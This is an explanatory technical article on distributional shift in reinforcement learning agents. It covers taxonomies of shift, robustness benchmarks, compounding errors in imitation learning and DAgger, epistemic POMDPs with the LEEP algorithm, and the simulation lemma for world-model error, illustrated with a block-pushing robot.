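# Distributional shift and the limits of internal models in reinforcement learning agents

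## What does it mean for a trained agent to leave its training distribution?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The agent gathers experience in some range of situations, perhaps one simulator or one workshop, and its designers then put it to work in others. *Distributional shift* is the difference between the distribution of experience the agent learned from and the distribution it meets later. Situations that training never or very rarely produced are *out of distribution*. An ordinary agent has no mechanism that makes it stop in such situations. Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues point out in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that a deep reinforcement learning system returns an action in any situation, even one that has nothing in common with its training.

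Suppose a robot arm has learned to push a block across a table so that the block stops on a painted mark. It has practiced on only one wooden table. Then someone moves the arm to a table with a slippery plastic top.

### The task and the agent

The standard description of such a task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of the possible states, actions and rewards, and the probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. For the robot, a state is the positions and speeds of the arm and block, an action is the force the motors apply for the next tenth of a second, and the reward is 1 when the block stops on the mark and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. This assumes that the designer chose the state well, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design,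 changing conditions and partial observability as ways the assumption can fail. The robot's state leaves out friction, which does no harm as long as there is only one table.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Later rewards normally count for less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) that fits the robot well, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

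The discount factor γ can also be read as a probability of 1−γ that the interaction ends at each step. The expected length of the interaction is then about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is called the *effective horizon*. At ten steps a second, this is two seconds for γ = 0.95 and ten seconds for γ = 0.99. Failures that occur much later than this have little effect on the agent's choices.

The *visitation distribution* is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. If the robot nearly always pushes the block down the middle of the table, nearly all of its visitation distribution is in the middle and almost none is at the edges. The distribution depends on both the policy and the table, so a change to either can change it.

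Some agents also have a *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens next given the current situation and an action. Murphy describes two ways to use one. The agent can plan each time it acts. It runs many candidate sequences of actions through the model, picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first action, and plans again from the resulting situation. Alternatively, the agent can use the model to train a policy on imagined *rollouts* (a rollout is a sequence of steps, real or imagined). Both kinds of agent are model-based. Model-free agents don't use such a predictor and instead adjust a policy, or estimates of value, directly from real experience. Some systems fall in between, such as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, whose model learns to predict rewards, values and good moves.

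A block that leaves the robot's arm at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration of gravity. At one metre per second, it slides 13 centimetres on the old table if μ = 0.4, and 51 centimetres on the new, slippery table if μ = 0.1. A model-based robot aiming for a mark 13 centimetres away plans for the old friction and overshoots by 38 centimetres. A model-free robot makes no prediction, but it has learned a release speed that suits the old table, so it overshoots by the same distance. The model-based robot can then compare its prediction with the outcome and, once it has corrected the prediction, plan again for the same mark, while the model-free robot usually has to find the new speed through more trials.

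### Two kinds of not knowing

Even on the old table, dust and grain scatter the block's stopping point by a centimetre or so when the robot repeats the same shove, and practice cannot remove that scatter. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning it can come from random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the agent's own later choices. On the plastic table, the robot has no data about how far blocks slide. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and data can reduce it. Ten shoves with a one-centimetre scatter would pin down the average slide to about 0.3 centimetres, but the stopping point of the eleventh would still be uncertain by about a centimetre.

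Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's inputs. Suppose the robot spends half its time on each table and cannot sense friction. For a model that sees only positions and speeds, the outcome of a shove is equally likely to be 13 or 51 centimetres, and this uncertainty counts as aleatoric. A friction sensor would remove it, but the model's inputs would then include combinations of friction and speed that the robot has never tried. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes the general trade-off, in which adding an input can lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty because the same data leave more of the larger input space empty.

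Some researchers think the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do more harm than good. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the literature attaches several different quantities to each word. A popular formula for epistemic uncertainty takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of a model's overall prediction and subtracts the average entropy that would remain if one knew the model's parameters. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that, with finite data, the result is only an estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove, and it can be a bad one. They also reject the common assumption that this number must rise as inputs move away from the training data. The figure the robot's software computes may therefore differ from the robot's true ignorance about plastic.

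### What can change, and when

"The conditions changed" is a vague complaint. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make it precise by writing down everything that happens in one step of interaction. There is a state s; the agent receives an observation o of it; it takes an action a; a next state s′ and a reward r follow. The joint probability of all five factors into

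p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′).

Each factor has its own mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. Only the initial state of an episode is a separate source, because the transition dynamics produce every later state.

| Component | What a change would look like for the robot |
|---|---|
| Starting states | The block starts at the left edge instead of the right |
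| Observations | Someone knocks the camera askew |
| Execution of the policy | Engineers round the network's numbers so that it fits on a cheaper chip |
| Transition dynamics | The table is slippery |
| Rewards | The owner moves from paying for accuracy to paying for speed |

Haider and colleagues had earlier sorted the hazards facing a warehouse vehicle by the elements of the MDP, and traced each hazard to one or two of them. The newer scheme adds the observation mechanism and separates the policy, which learning is supposed to alter, from the machinery that executes it. Some of its assignments are matters of convention. Wibowo and colleagues count disturbances that arise after the agent has chosen its action as changes in the transition dynamics, so they would put a worn motor that delivers half the force in that category, though it could also be seen as faulty execution.

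Shifts also differ in when they happen. The robot may learn on wood and then go to work on plastic, a change between training and deployment that Wibowo and colleagues call *out-of-distribution generalization*. Or it may still be learning at its old table when somebody spills oil on the table, a change during use that they call *non-stationarity*. They also allow for combinations of the two. In either case, the rule behind the events has to change. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule change the scene at every step without causing a shift, but a shift occurs if they start to move two cells per step.

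This kind of shift may not show up in what the agent sees. In one of their examples, an agent starts on the left 70 percent of the time and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left 30 percent of the time, and the camera mirrors the scene. In both cases, the camera shows the agent starting on the left 70 percent of the time. Two components have changed, but the observations can stay the same until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

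### A changed world, a wrong model and a new route

Suppose the robot's predictions fail. A different table is one explanation, but the same failure can occur on the old one.

The model may have been wrong all along. Suppose the robot released blocks only at 0.4 and 0.5 metres per second in training, and saw them slide 2.0 and 3.2 centimetres. A model that extends the straight line through those two points predicts a slide of about 9 centimetres at one metre per second, but the block slides 13. The friction is the same as in training, so the error comes from the curve the model learned.

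An agent can also leave its training distribution because its policy changes, even if the environment doesn't. If a cautious technician supplied all the training data and kept the block in the middle of the table, a policy that learns from those data may find a shorter route along the edge, where there are few data. This is the normal situation in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. As the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, world models have this problem too, because the new policy leads to states and actions that are unfamiliar to the model.

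Many authors use "distributional shift" for all of this. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) divides the shift into "model bias", where the model's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones, and "policy shift", where the current policy chooses actions differently from the policy that produced the training data. In a one-dimensional grid world, a biased model led to both overestimates and underestimates of value. Wibowo and colleagues reserve the term for a change in one of the five mechanisms, so their definition excludes both model bias and ordinary learning.

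The broad usage is convenient for asking whether an agent's predictions still hold, since all of these cases are unfamiliar to the agent. The narrow usage is better for choosing a repair, because each cause needs a different one. If the table is new, the model needs data from that table. If the model has learned the wrong curve, it needs data from faster shoves on the old table, or a better class of model should replace it. If the policy has moved outside its training data, it needs either more data along the edge or an incentive to stay in the middle. In practice, the causes also mix. For example, a block that slides too far on plastic ends up near the edge, where the model was already inaccurate.

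### Robust to what?

Wibowo and colleagues tested whether an agent that copes with one of the five changes also copes with the others. They used a simulated 30-by-30 grid in which an agent must get past ten obstacles to reach a goal while seeing only the cells around it. They compared three standard algorithms, none of which uses a world model. DQN estimates the value of every action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, and PPO also limits the size of each adjustment. Each agent trained for 400 episodes, encountering one change after episode 250 and continuing to learn afterward. The experimenters repeated every condition five times.

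The starting position moved from the bottom side to the right side, and the window of cells shifted by one cell in both directions. The scores the agent uses to pick its actions became coarser. The obstacles, which had been stationary, began to move one cell per step. The reward for a step changed from −0.0001 to −0.1, for a collision from −10 to −1, and for reaching the goal from +10 to +1.

| Success rate, percent | DQN | A2C | PPO |
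|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| End of run, after a change in starting states | 48 | 81 | 62 |
| … in observations | 61 | 65 | 90 |
| … in execution of the policy | 77 | 78 | 83 |
| … in transition dynamics | 91 | 44 | 40 |
| … in rewards | 68 | 61 | 62 |

DQN's success rate barely fell with moving obstacles but halved when the starting side changed. PPO ended below DQN with moving obstacles, at 40 percent, and above it with the displaced camera window, at 90 percent. (The 90 is higher than PPO's starting figure because PPO was still improving when the change came.) The choice between DQN and PPO would therefore have depended on whether someone tested only the obstacles or only the camera. Wibowo and colleagues also compute a composite score from performance before and after the change, final performance and speed of recovery, and the winner by that score is the same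 as by success rate in every row.

With five runs per condition, the spread is wide, and the small gaps in the rows for execution and rewards may well be noise. We also can't tell from the table which component matters most, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of a one-cell displacement of the view with that of a moving obstacle. The results also provide little information about the first moments after a change. The success rate is a running average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can move it by at most two percentage points, which is enough to explain why the measured "immediate impact" is close to zero everywhere.

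Larger benchmarks show a similar pattern, though. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built more than sixty tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, in which an experimenter can disturb observations, actions, rewards or the environment. They found serious weaknesses in every algorithm they tested, including some designed for robustness. They tested different algorithms under different disturbances, so their results don't provide an overall ranking. But they also took PPO trained on one task, a simulated running robot, and added random noise of the same nominal size to either its observations or its actions. Noise in the observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901, while noise in the actions cut it only to 3,790.

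*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight algorithms for agents that see through a camera, testing them without further learning in altered versions of driving, navigation, locomotion and manipulation tasks. No algorithm did best in every test. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G, which starts from a network trained on ordinary photographs, kept a 60 percent success rate under severe colour changes, against 32 percent for SGQN, a method that singles out the pixels that matter for the decision. Under severe changes of camera position, SGQN kept 51 percent and PIE-G fell to 16 percent. All the methods did badly when the layout of the roads changed or when a different robot arm replaced the one from training. Yuan and colleagues observe that these changes affect what the agent's actions do, not just how the scene looks.

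Ranking methods by the share of performance they lose can mislead. When the roads changed, DrQ lost about 58 percent of its performance by Wibowo and colleagues' estimate, while every other method lost more than 80 percent. But DrQ had scored about 38 in training, where most of the others scored about 90, and its score of 16 on the changed roads was only slightly better than the next best score of 13.

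A generally robust agent may still be possible, since the agents in these comparisons mostly trained under narrow conditions, and broader training might carry over from one kind of change to another. But the results are a reason to specify which changes a method is robust to, instead of just calling it "robust". Wibowo and colleagues reviewed eleven published studies of robustness and adaptation and found none that tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the execution of the policy, though their selection was illustrative and such studies may exist elsewhere. For the robot, a claim that someone could rely on would include the range of friction, whether the robot kept learning at the new table, and its success rate there.

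## Why does a change of conditions hurt an agent more than a classifier?

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. If a new camera raises its error rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, it makes one mistake per hundred photographs instead of one per thousand, but those mistakes don't lead to others, because a wrong label has no effect on which photograph comes next. An agent's actions affect which situations it faces next, so one mistake can take it into situations it never trained for, where it is likely to make more. An agent that has misjudged its new conditions may also repeat the same wrong action at every step, losing reward each time because of a single gap in its training.

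### One mistake leads to another

Researchers worked out how much such chains of mistakes hurt an agent in *imitation learning*, where the agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from reward. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations, with the states the expert visited as inputs and the actions the expert took there as labels.

Suppose a technician shows the robot how to push a block along a painted line for T steps. The robot learns to copy the technician, but on average it takes a different action in a fraction ε of the states the technician visits. A classifier with error rate ε would make Tε mistakes on T separate inputs. But Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the robot's expected number of steps off the line can exceed the technician's by as much as T²ε.

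Let εₜ be the probability that the robot and the technician choose different actions at step t, in a state taken from the demonstrations. Until their first disagreement, the robot visits exactly the states the technician would have visited, so the probability that they first disagree at step t is at most εₜ. From then on the robot could be in any state, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected extra loss is therefore at most the sum of εₜ(T − t + 1) over all steps. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T and the εₜ sum to Tε, this is at most T²ε.

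If the robot has a 1 percent chance of error per step and never recovers from a mistake, it is still on the line after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of steps off the line in a run of 100 is then the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over all 100 steps, or about 37. If the robot recovers at once, the expected number is 1. Without recovery, it spends about 0.5 steps off the line in a run of 10 and about 2.0 in a run of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected time off the line. The growth slows in longer runs because the robot cannot spend more steps off the line than the run contains.

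By the same formula, the robot that never recovers spends about 5 of its 100 steps off the line at an error rate of 0.1 percent, and about 37 if a new table raises the rate to 1 percent. With the same rise in error rate, the classifier with the new camera went from 0.1 mistakes per hundred photographs to 1.

Mistakes can grow in this way even when failure is not permanent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes corresponds to a sequence in which an error persists until a second error cancels it. At an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about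 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

### Learning to recover

The quadratic bound is based on the worst that can happen after a mistake. Ross and colleagues use u for an upper bound on the extra cost of one wrong action by the robot if the technician then takes over for the rest of the run. If the block is a centimetre off the line, the technician can correct it with the next push, and u is about 1. If the block has fallen off the table, u is the number of steps that remain.

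The second change is to measure ε in the states that the robot reaches. The extra cost is then at most uTε. The proof compares a series of runs in which the robot acts for the first k steps and the technician acts for the rest, with k going from 0 to T. Raising k by one changes who acts at only one step. This adds at most u if the two disagree there and nothing if they agree, so each change adds at most uε on average, and all T changes add at most uTε. At an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, the bound equals u, so it is 1 when u = 1 and 100 when u = 100.

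The robot must therefore have learned how to recover, even when recovery is easy. A robot that has only watched flawless demonstrations may rarely choose a different action from the technician in the states the technician reaches, but do so constantly in the states it reaches itself.

The algorithm DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") addresses this by collecting data in the states the learner reaches. It trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations, lets that policy act, and asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached. It adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, so the guarantee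 is only useful if some available policy can imitate the expert across those states. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, meaning one with a single, well-defined minimum. Linear models can satisfy this assumption, but deep neural networks generally do not.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart drives at fixed speed on a track that floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering, and a linear controller learned to steer from a shrunken image of the screen. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more demonstrations, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovery. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier method that gradually mixes learned policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

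The cause is clearer in a version of *Super Mario Bros.* The expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, and got stuck. More demonstrations did not help, because the expert never got stuck. DAgger collected data from these positions, and the policy trained on that data learned to get out of them. The best version travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

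In a third test, on handwriting recognition, a program read words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. Ross and colleagues note that the program's own output is only a small part of its input, since the image of the next letter doesn't depend on its previous guess. This fits the explanation, because mistakes should compound less when actions have less influence on later inputs.

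### Does the cost really grow with the square of the length?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between learning from recorded demonstrations and learning with an expert on call is much smaller than many researchers thought. For more than a decade, those researchers had taken the T²ε bound as a reason to think that learning from recorded demonstrations is fundamentally worse. Foster and colleagues accept the bound, which takes the error rate ε as given, but they ask how many demonstrations an agent needs. That number depends on how ε itself changes with the length of the task.

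They analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes a policy by log(1/p) when it gave probability p to the expert's action. This is also the usual loss for training language models. Their proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. In the example above, the chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. A run can lose at most its total reward R, so the expected loss is at most R times that chance. If the expert is deterministic and the set of policies under consideration includes the expert's own, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

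8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and n the number of complete demonstrations. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is about 8.5 percent of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R is T and the loss grows linearly with T. The older analysis got T² by combining two worst cases that cannot happen together under these conditions. The per-step error is highest when the disagreements cluster in a few runs, but the damage per disagreement is highest when each one ruins a separate run. If the task becomes twice as long, keeping the total loss below a fixed level takes about twice as many demonstrations by the new analysis, and four times as many by the old one.

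Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better in general. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, they varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The loss hardly depended on the length, and in the Atari game it fell somewhat as runs became longer. The loss increased with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order. The policy for that task has to become more complex as the sequence gets longer, so the theory doesn't predict a constant loss.

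The conditions matter a great deal, though. The agent must use the same network at every step, or at least share most of its parameters between steps. If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can help again. If the expert acts randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with the square of the length. And if no available policy matches the expert exactly, the remaining per-step error can again cost up to RT times its size, at least for cloning that simply counts disagreements. (There is a stricter way to measure the mismatch under which the logarithmic loss avoids this.)

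Foster and colleagues gave the imitator in their experiments the same architecture as the expert, so it was capable of matching the expert. This was almost certainly not true in the older game experiments, where a linear controller had to copy a human in one game and a planner with access to the game's internal state in the other. A robot that copies a human technician is probably closer to those older experiments. Foster and colleagues expect that the instability of cloning and the benefits of interaction are real in practice, and conclude that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

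### Small errors in continuous actions

Robots raise a further problem because their actions are continuous. If the technician pushes with a force of 2 newtons and the robot pushes with 2.01, they disagree by a strict count, and the robot will disagree in this sense at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can bring its average error on certain smooth functions down to about 1/n with n examples and still expect to be wrong everywhere by the strict count. With ε = 1, the bounds above rule nothing out. The effect of small errors depends on whether the system damps or amplifies them.

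Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can be unsafe even in a *stable* system, in which the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially. They construct tasks that are stable both when nobody steers and when the expert does, and in which the expert's behaviour is smooth and deterministic. For any imitator that is also smooth and deterministic, and reacts only to the current state, the error in use can exceed the achievable training error by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning.

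The construction uses two possible worlds. All the demonstrations near the target stay on a single line, where both worlds and both experts behave identically, so the imitator cannot tell from the data which world it is in. Eventually a small error pushes it sideways off the line. Let a be the strength of its sideways response. For one choice of constants, each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in the first world and by a − 0.875 in the second. These factors differ by 2.375, so whatever a is, at least one of them has an absolute value of about 1.19 or more. A response that shrinks the deviation in the first world makes it grow in the second. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but then the imitator would fail to copy the expert on the line.

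In a simulation of such a task, the imitator's deviation in use went up during training while its error on held-out demonstrations went down. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the stable system damped them. Two techniques popular in robotics reduced the problem. In *action chunking*, the robot chooses several actions at once, here four or eight, and carries them out without making new observations. During each chunk it cannot feed its own deviation back into its actions, so the system's natural stability has time to reduce that deviation. *Diffusion policies*, which draw actions from a learned distribution that can have several peaks, also did better than ordinary cloning.

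If the system is unstable without the expert, the factor in the worst case grows like 2ᵀ (again up to a ceiling), and no choice of policy helps, but varied data can. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain cloning grows only linearly with T if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's steering stabilizes the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) turns this into a practical method by adding noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions during the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system off the usual path, so the data include the expert's corrections. According to the paper's analysis, there is in theory no need to query the expert repeatedly, so a designer could get the main benefit of DAgger from one round of data collection.

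The exponential results concern specially constructed tasks, and they don't imply that robots usually fail this way. The walking figure in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its loss did not grow between 50 and 500 steps. For designers the practical lesson is about testing. A low error on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a robot will stay on course, and they should also let it act and measure where it goes. (Errors can grow over time inside a world model too, which is the subject of the next section.)

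### How a visible task becomes partly hidden

The agent's earlier mistakes came from copying its expert imperfectly, but an agent that has learned to act perfectly in every training situation can still choose badly in a new one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain this with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. In each zoo, it can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so reinforcement learning teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo with an unfamiliar drawing, it may read the map correctly only 80 percent of the time. Looking through the windows would then be better, but the robot has learned not to.

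The map contains all the necessary information, so the task is an ordinary MDP. But the robot's training does not determine how to read a new map, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from the robot even though it can see the map.

The block-pushing robot has the same problem. Suppose its camera shows the colour and grain of the table, and these always determine the friction. After training on five tables, the robot comes to its first green one. Its experience is consistent with green tables being rough and also with their being slippery, so it can't predict how far the block will slide, even though it can see everything relevant.

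Ghosh and colleagues formalize this. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each MDP the agent might face, and update it with the training data. The result is a distribution over the MDPs that still fit the data. They then define a new task. Each episode of this task uses a single MDP, drawn from that distribution at the start. The full state is the pair (MDP, current state), but the agent sees only the current state.

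In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. This one is an *epistemic POMDP* because the agent could have learned the hidden part from more data. If the prior is right, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real, unknown world, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best way to act after limited training. Nobody knows the right prior for a complicated environment, so the result defines the best policy but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

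### Why the best policy needs memory or randomness

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This is no longer true in a POMDP, because the outcomes of earlier actions give information about the hidden part of the state. If a gentle push sends the block a long way across the green table, the robot should remember that and push more softly next time.

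In a guessing game, an agent sees a picture and has to name what is in it. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Suppose that, after training, the probabilities of three labels for a new picture are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Strategy | Expected return |
|---|---|
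| Always guess the most likely label | −4.00 |
| Guess all three labels with equal probability | −1.67 |
| Guess with the best fixed probabilities (52, 33 and 15 percent) | −1.37 |
| Go from the most to the least likely label and never repeat one | −0.49 |

The first strategy is right with probability 0.6. Otherwise it repeats the same mistake forever, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so its expected return is 0.4 × (−10) = −4. Elimination incurs a penalty of 1 with probability 0.3 and 1.9 with probability 0.1, so its expected return is −0.49. An agent without memory cannot eliminate labels, but it can avoid getting stuck by choosing at random. The first strategy would be optimal if there were only one guess, as in ordinary classification. The label is equally uncertain in both cases, but repeated guesses let the penalties accumulate.

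Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with FashionMNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained DQN, the value-estimating algorithm from the previous section, on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. To rule out poor exploration as the cause of any failure, they gave it the result of every possible guess for every training picture. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and with a classifier that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on the new ones. An episode lasted up to 20 guesses, and DQN made 20 wrong guesses on each picture it misjudged, while elimination among ten labels can make at most 9.

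Adding randomness to a policy is a common precaution in reinforcement learning, but Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, points out that the randomness should match how uncertain the agent is about each decision. Consider a maze with ten successive left-or-right choices, whose exit is either at the far left or at the far right. An agent without memory should toss a coin at the first junction and then keep going in the same direction, which succeeds in half of all attempts. If it also has a 10 percent chance of turning the wrong way at each of the nine later junctions, its success rate falls to about 19 percent.

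### Actions that are best in no candidate world

Choosing the best policy for the most probable world can fail badly. In an example based on a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, an action earns a reward of 1 in one possible world, which has probability 0.99, and loses 199 in another, which has probability 0.01. Always taking this action is optimal with 99 percent probability, but its expected reward is −1 per step. Choosing at random between it and an action that always earns 0 halves the expected loss.

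Combining the policies that are best in each candidate world can also fail. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. Action A earns 1 in the first and −2 in the second, action B earns the reverse, and waiting earns 0 in both. Waiting is not the best action in either world, but A and B each have an expected reward of −0.5, so an agent without memory should wait. An agent with memory could do better by trying A once and switching to B if the result is bad.

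In the zoo, however, even an agent with memory may need an action that isn't the best one in any candidate world. Each candidate world has a correct way to read the map, and an agent that knew it would always go straight to the otters. Looking through the windows is therefore worse than going straight there in every candidate world, but it is still the right choice for an agent that doesn't know which reading is correct and gets it wrong more than 5 percent of the time. Training in known worlds tends to eliminate such cautious behaviour, because a better action is always available there.

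### The LEEP algorithm

Computing the epistemic POMDP is rarely possible for a realistic task, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP ("linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP"). LEEP trains several policies (four in their experiments), each on its own set of levels drawn at random, with replacement, from the available training levels. Each set stands for one candidate world. The policies learn by PPO, with a penalty for deviating from a combined policy, which is the one the agent uses after training.

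LEEP forms its combined policy by taking the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to one. Suppose three policies choose "left" with probability 0.99 and the fourth chooses "right" with probability 0.9. The combined policy chooses "right" 48 percent of the time, while a simple average would do so only 23 percent of the time. LEEP therefore continues to try actions that most of the policies reject, because under uncertainty one of them may be right. Where all four policies agree, the combined policy is nearly deterministic, so the randomness appears mainly where different training sets led to different behaviour.

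The tests used four games from Procgen, a benchmark whose levels a program generates at random. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP had clearly higher returns on these than ordinary PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two were about equal, though LEEP varied less between runs. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from, and LEEP avoided this decline. (A later section covers what happens as the number of training levels grows.)

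Using four policies explains only part of LEEP's gain over PPO. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and so did a version that averaged the policies instead of taking the highest probabilities. A similar method designed for learning several tasks at once sped up training but did not improve results on new levels the way LEEP did.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games, with five runs per game. They chose these games because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test performance there, so LEEP may help less where the gap is small. Limited computer memory kept them from using more than four candidate worlds, which they describe as a crude approximation. Their theorem guarantees the best policy for the sampled candidates only if the penalty is strong enough. For an effective horizon of 100 steps, rewards of up to 1 and four policies,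 the required weight is about 3,500. The experiments used a weight of 1 and a slightly different penalty, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover their good results.

LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can hedge by acting randomly but cannot rule out options they have already tried. Recurrent networks carry information from one step to the next, so they could in principle do this, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this may be why they have often generalized well in other studies. LEEP is also limited because it builds its candidate worlds by reshuffling levels the agent has already seen. If all 200 levels have the same friction, so do all four candidate worlds, and nothing in training pushes the policies to act differently from one another on a slippery floor.

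## How do small errors in a world model grow over a plan?

A world model predicts one step at a time, so to judge a 100-step plan, an agent applies the model 100 times, first to the present situation and then each time to the situation it has just predicted. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the *simulation lemma*, a limit on how wrong the resulting estimate of value can be, given how wrong the model is at each step.

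### The simulation lemma

Suppose the robot follows a fixed policy, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model predicts the rewards correctly but gets some next-state probabilities wrong. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let δ be the largest distance, over all states, between the real and predicted next-state distributions. If δ = 0.01, for example, the model could give the block a probability of 0 of falling off the table when the real probability is 0.01.

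Let V(s) be the real value of state s and V̂(s) its value under the model, and let P and P̂ be the real and predicted probabilities of the next state when the robot follows its policy. Both values consist of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives

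V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The sum with P − P̂ in it is the effect of a single wrong prediction. Every state is worth between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so misplacing a probability of δ changes the expected value by at most δ/(1−γ). The sum with V − V̂ in it is an average of the value errors in the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest value error in any state, Δ. Therefore Δ ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives

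Δ ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice for the same reason that T appears twice in the T²ε bound for imitation. Each wrong prediction can spoil everything that follows, and a longer plan contains more predictions. (Kearns and Singh stated their condition separately for each possible next state, and later work replaced it with a total over next states.)

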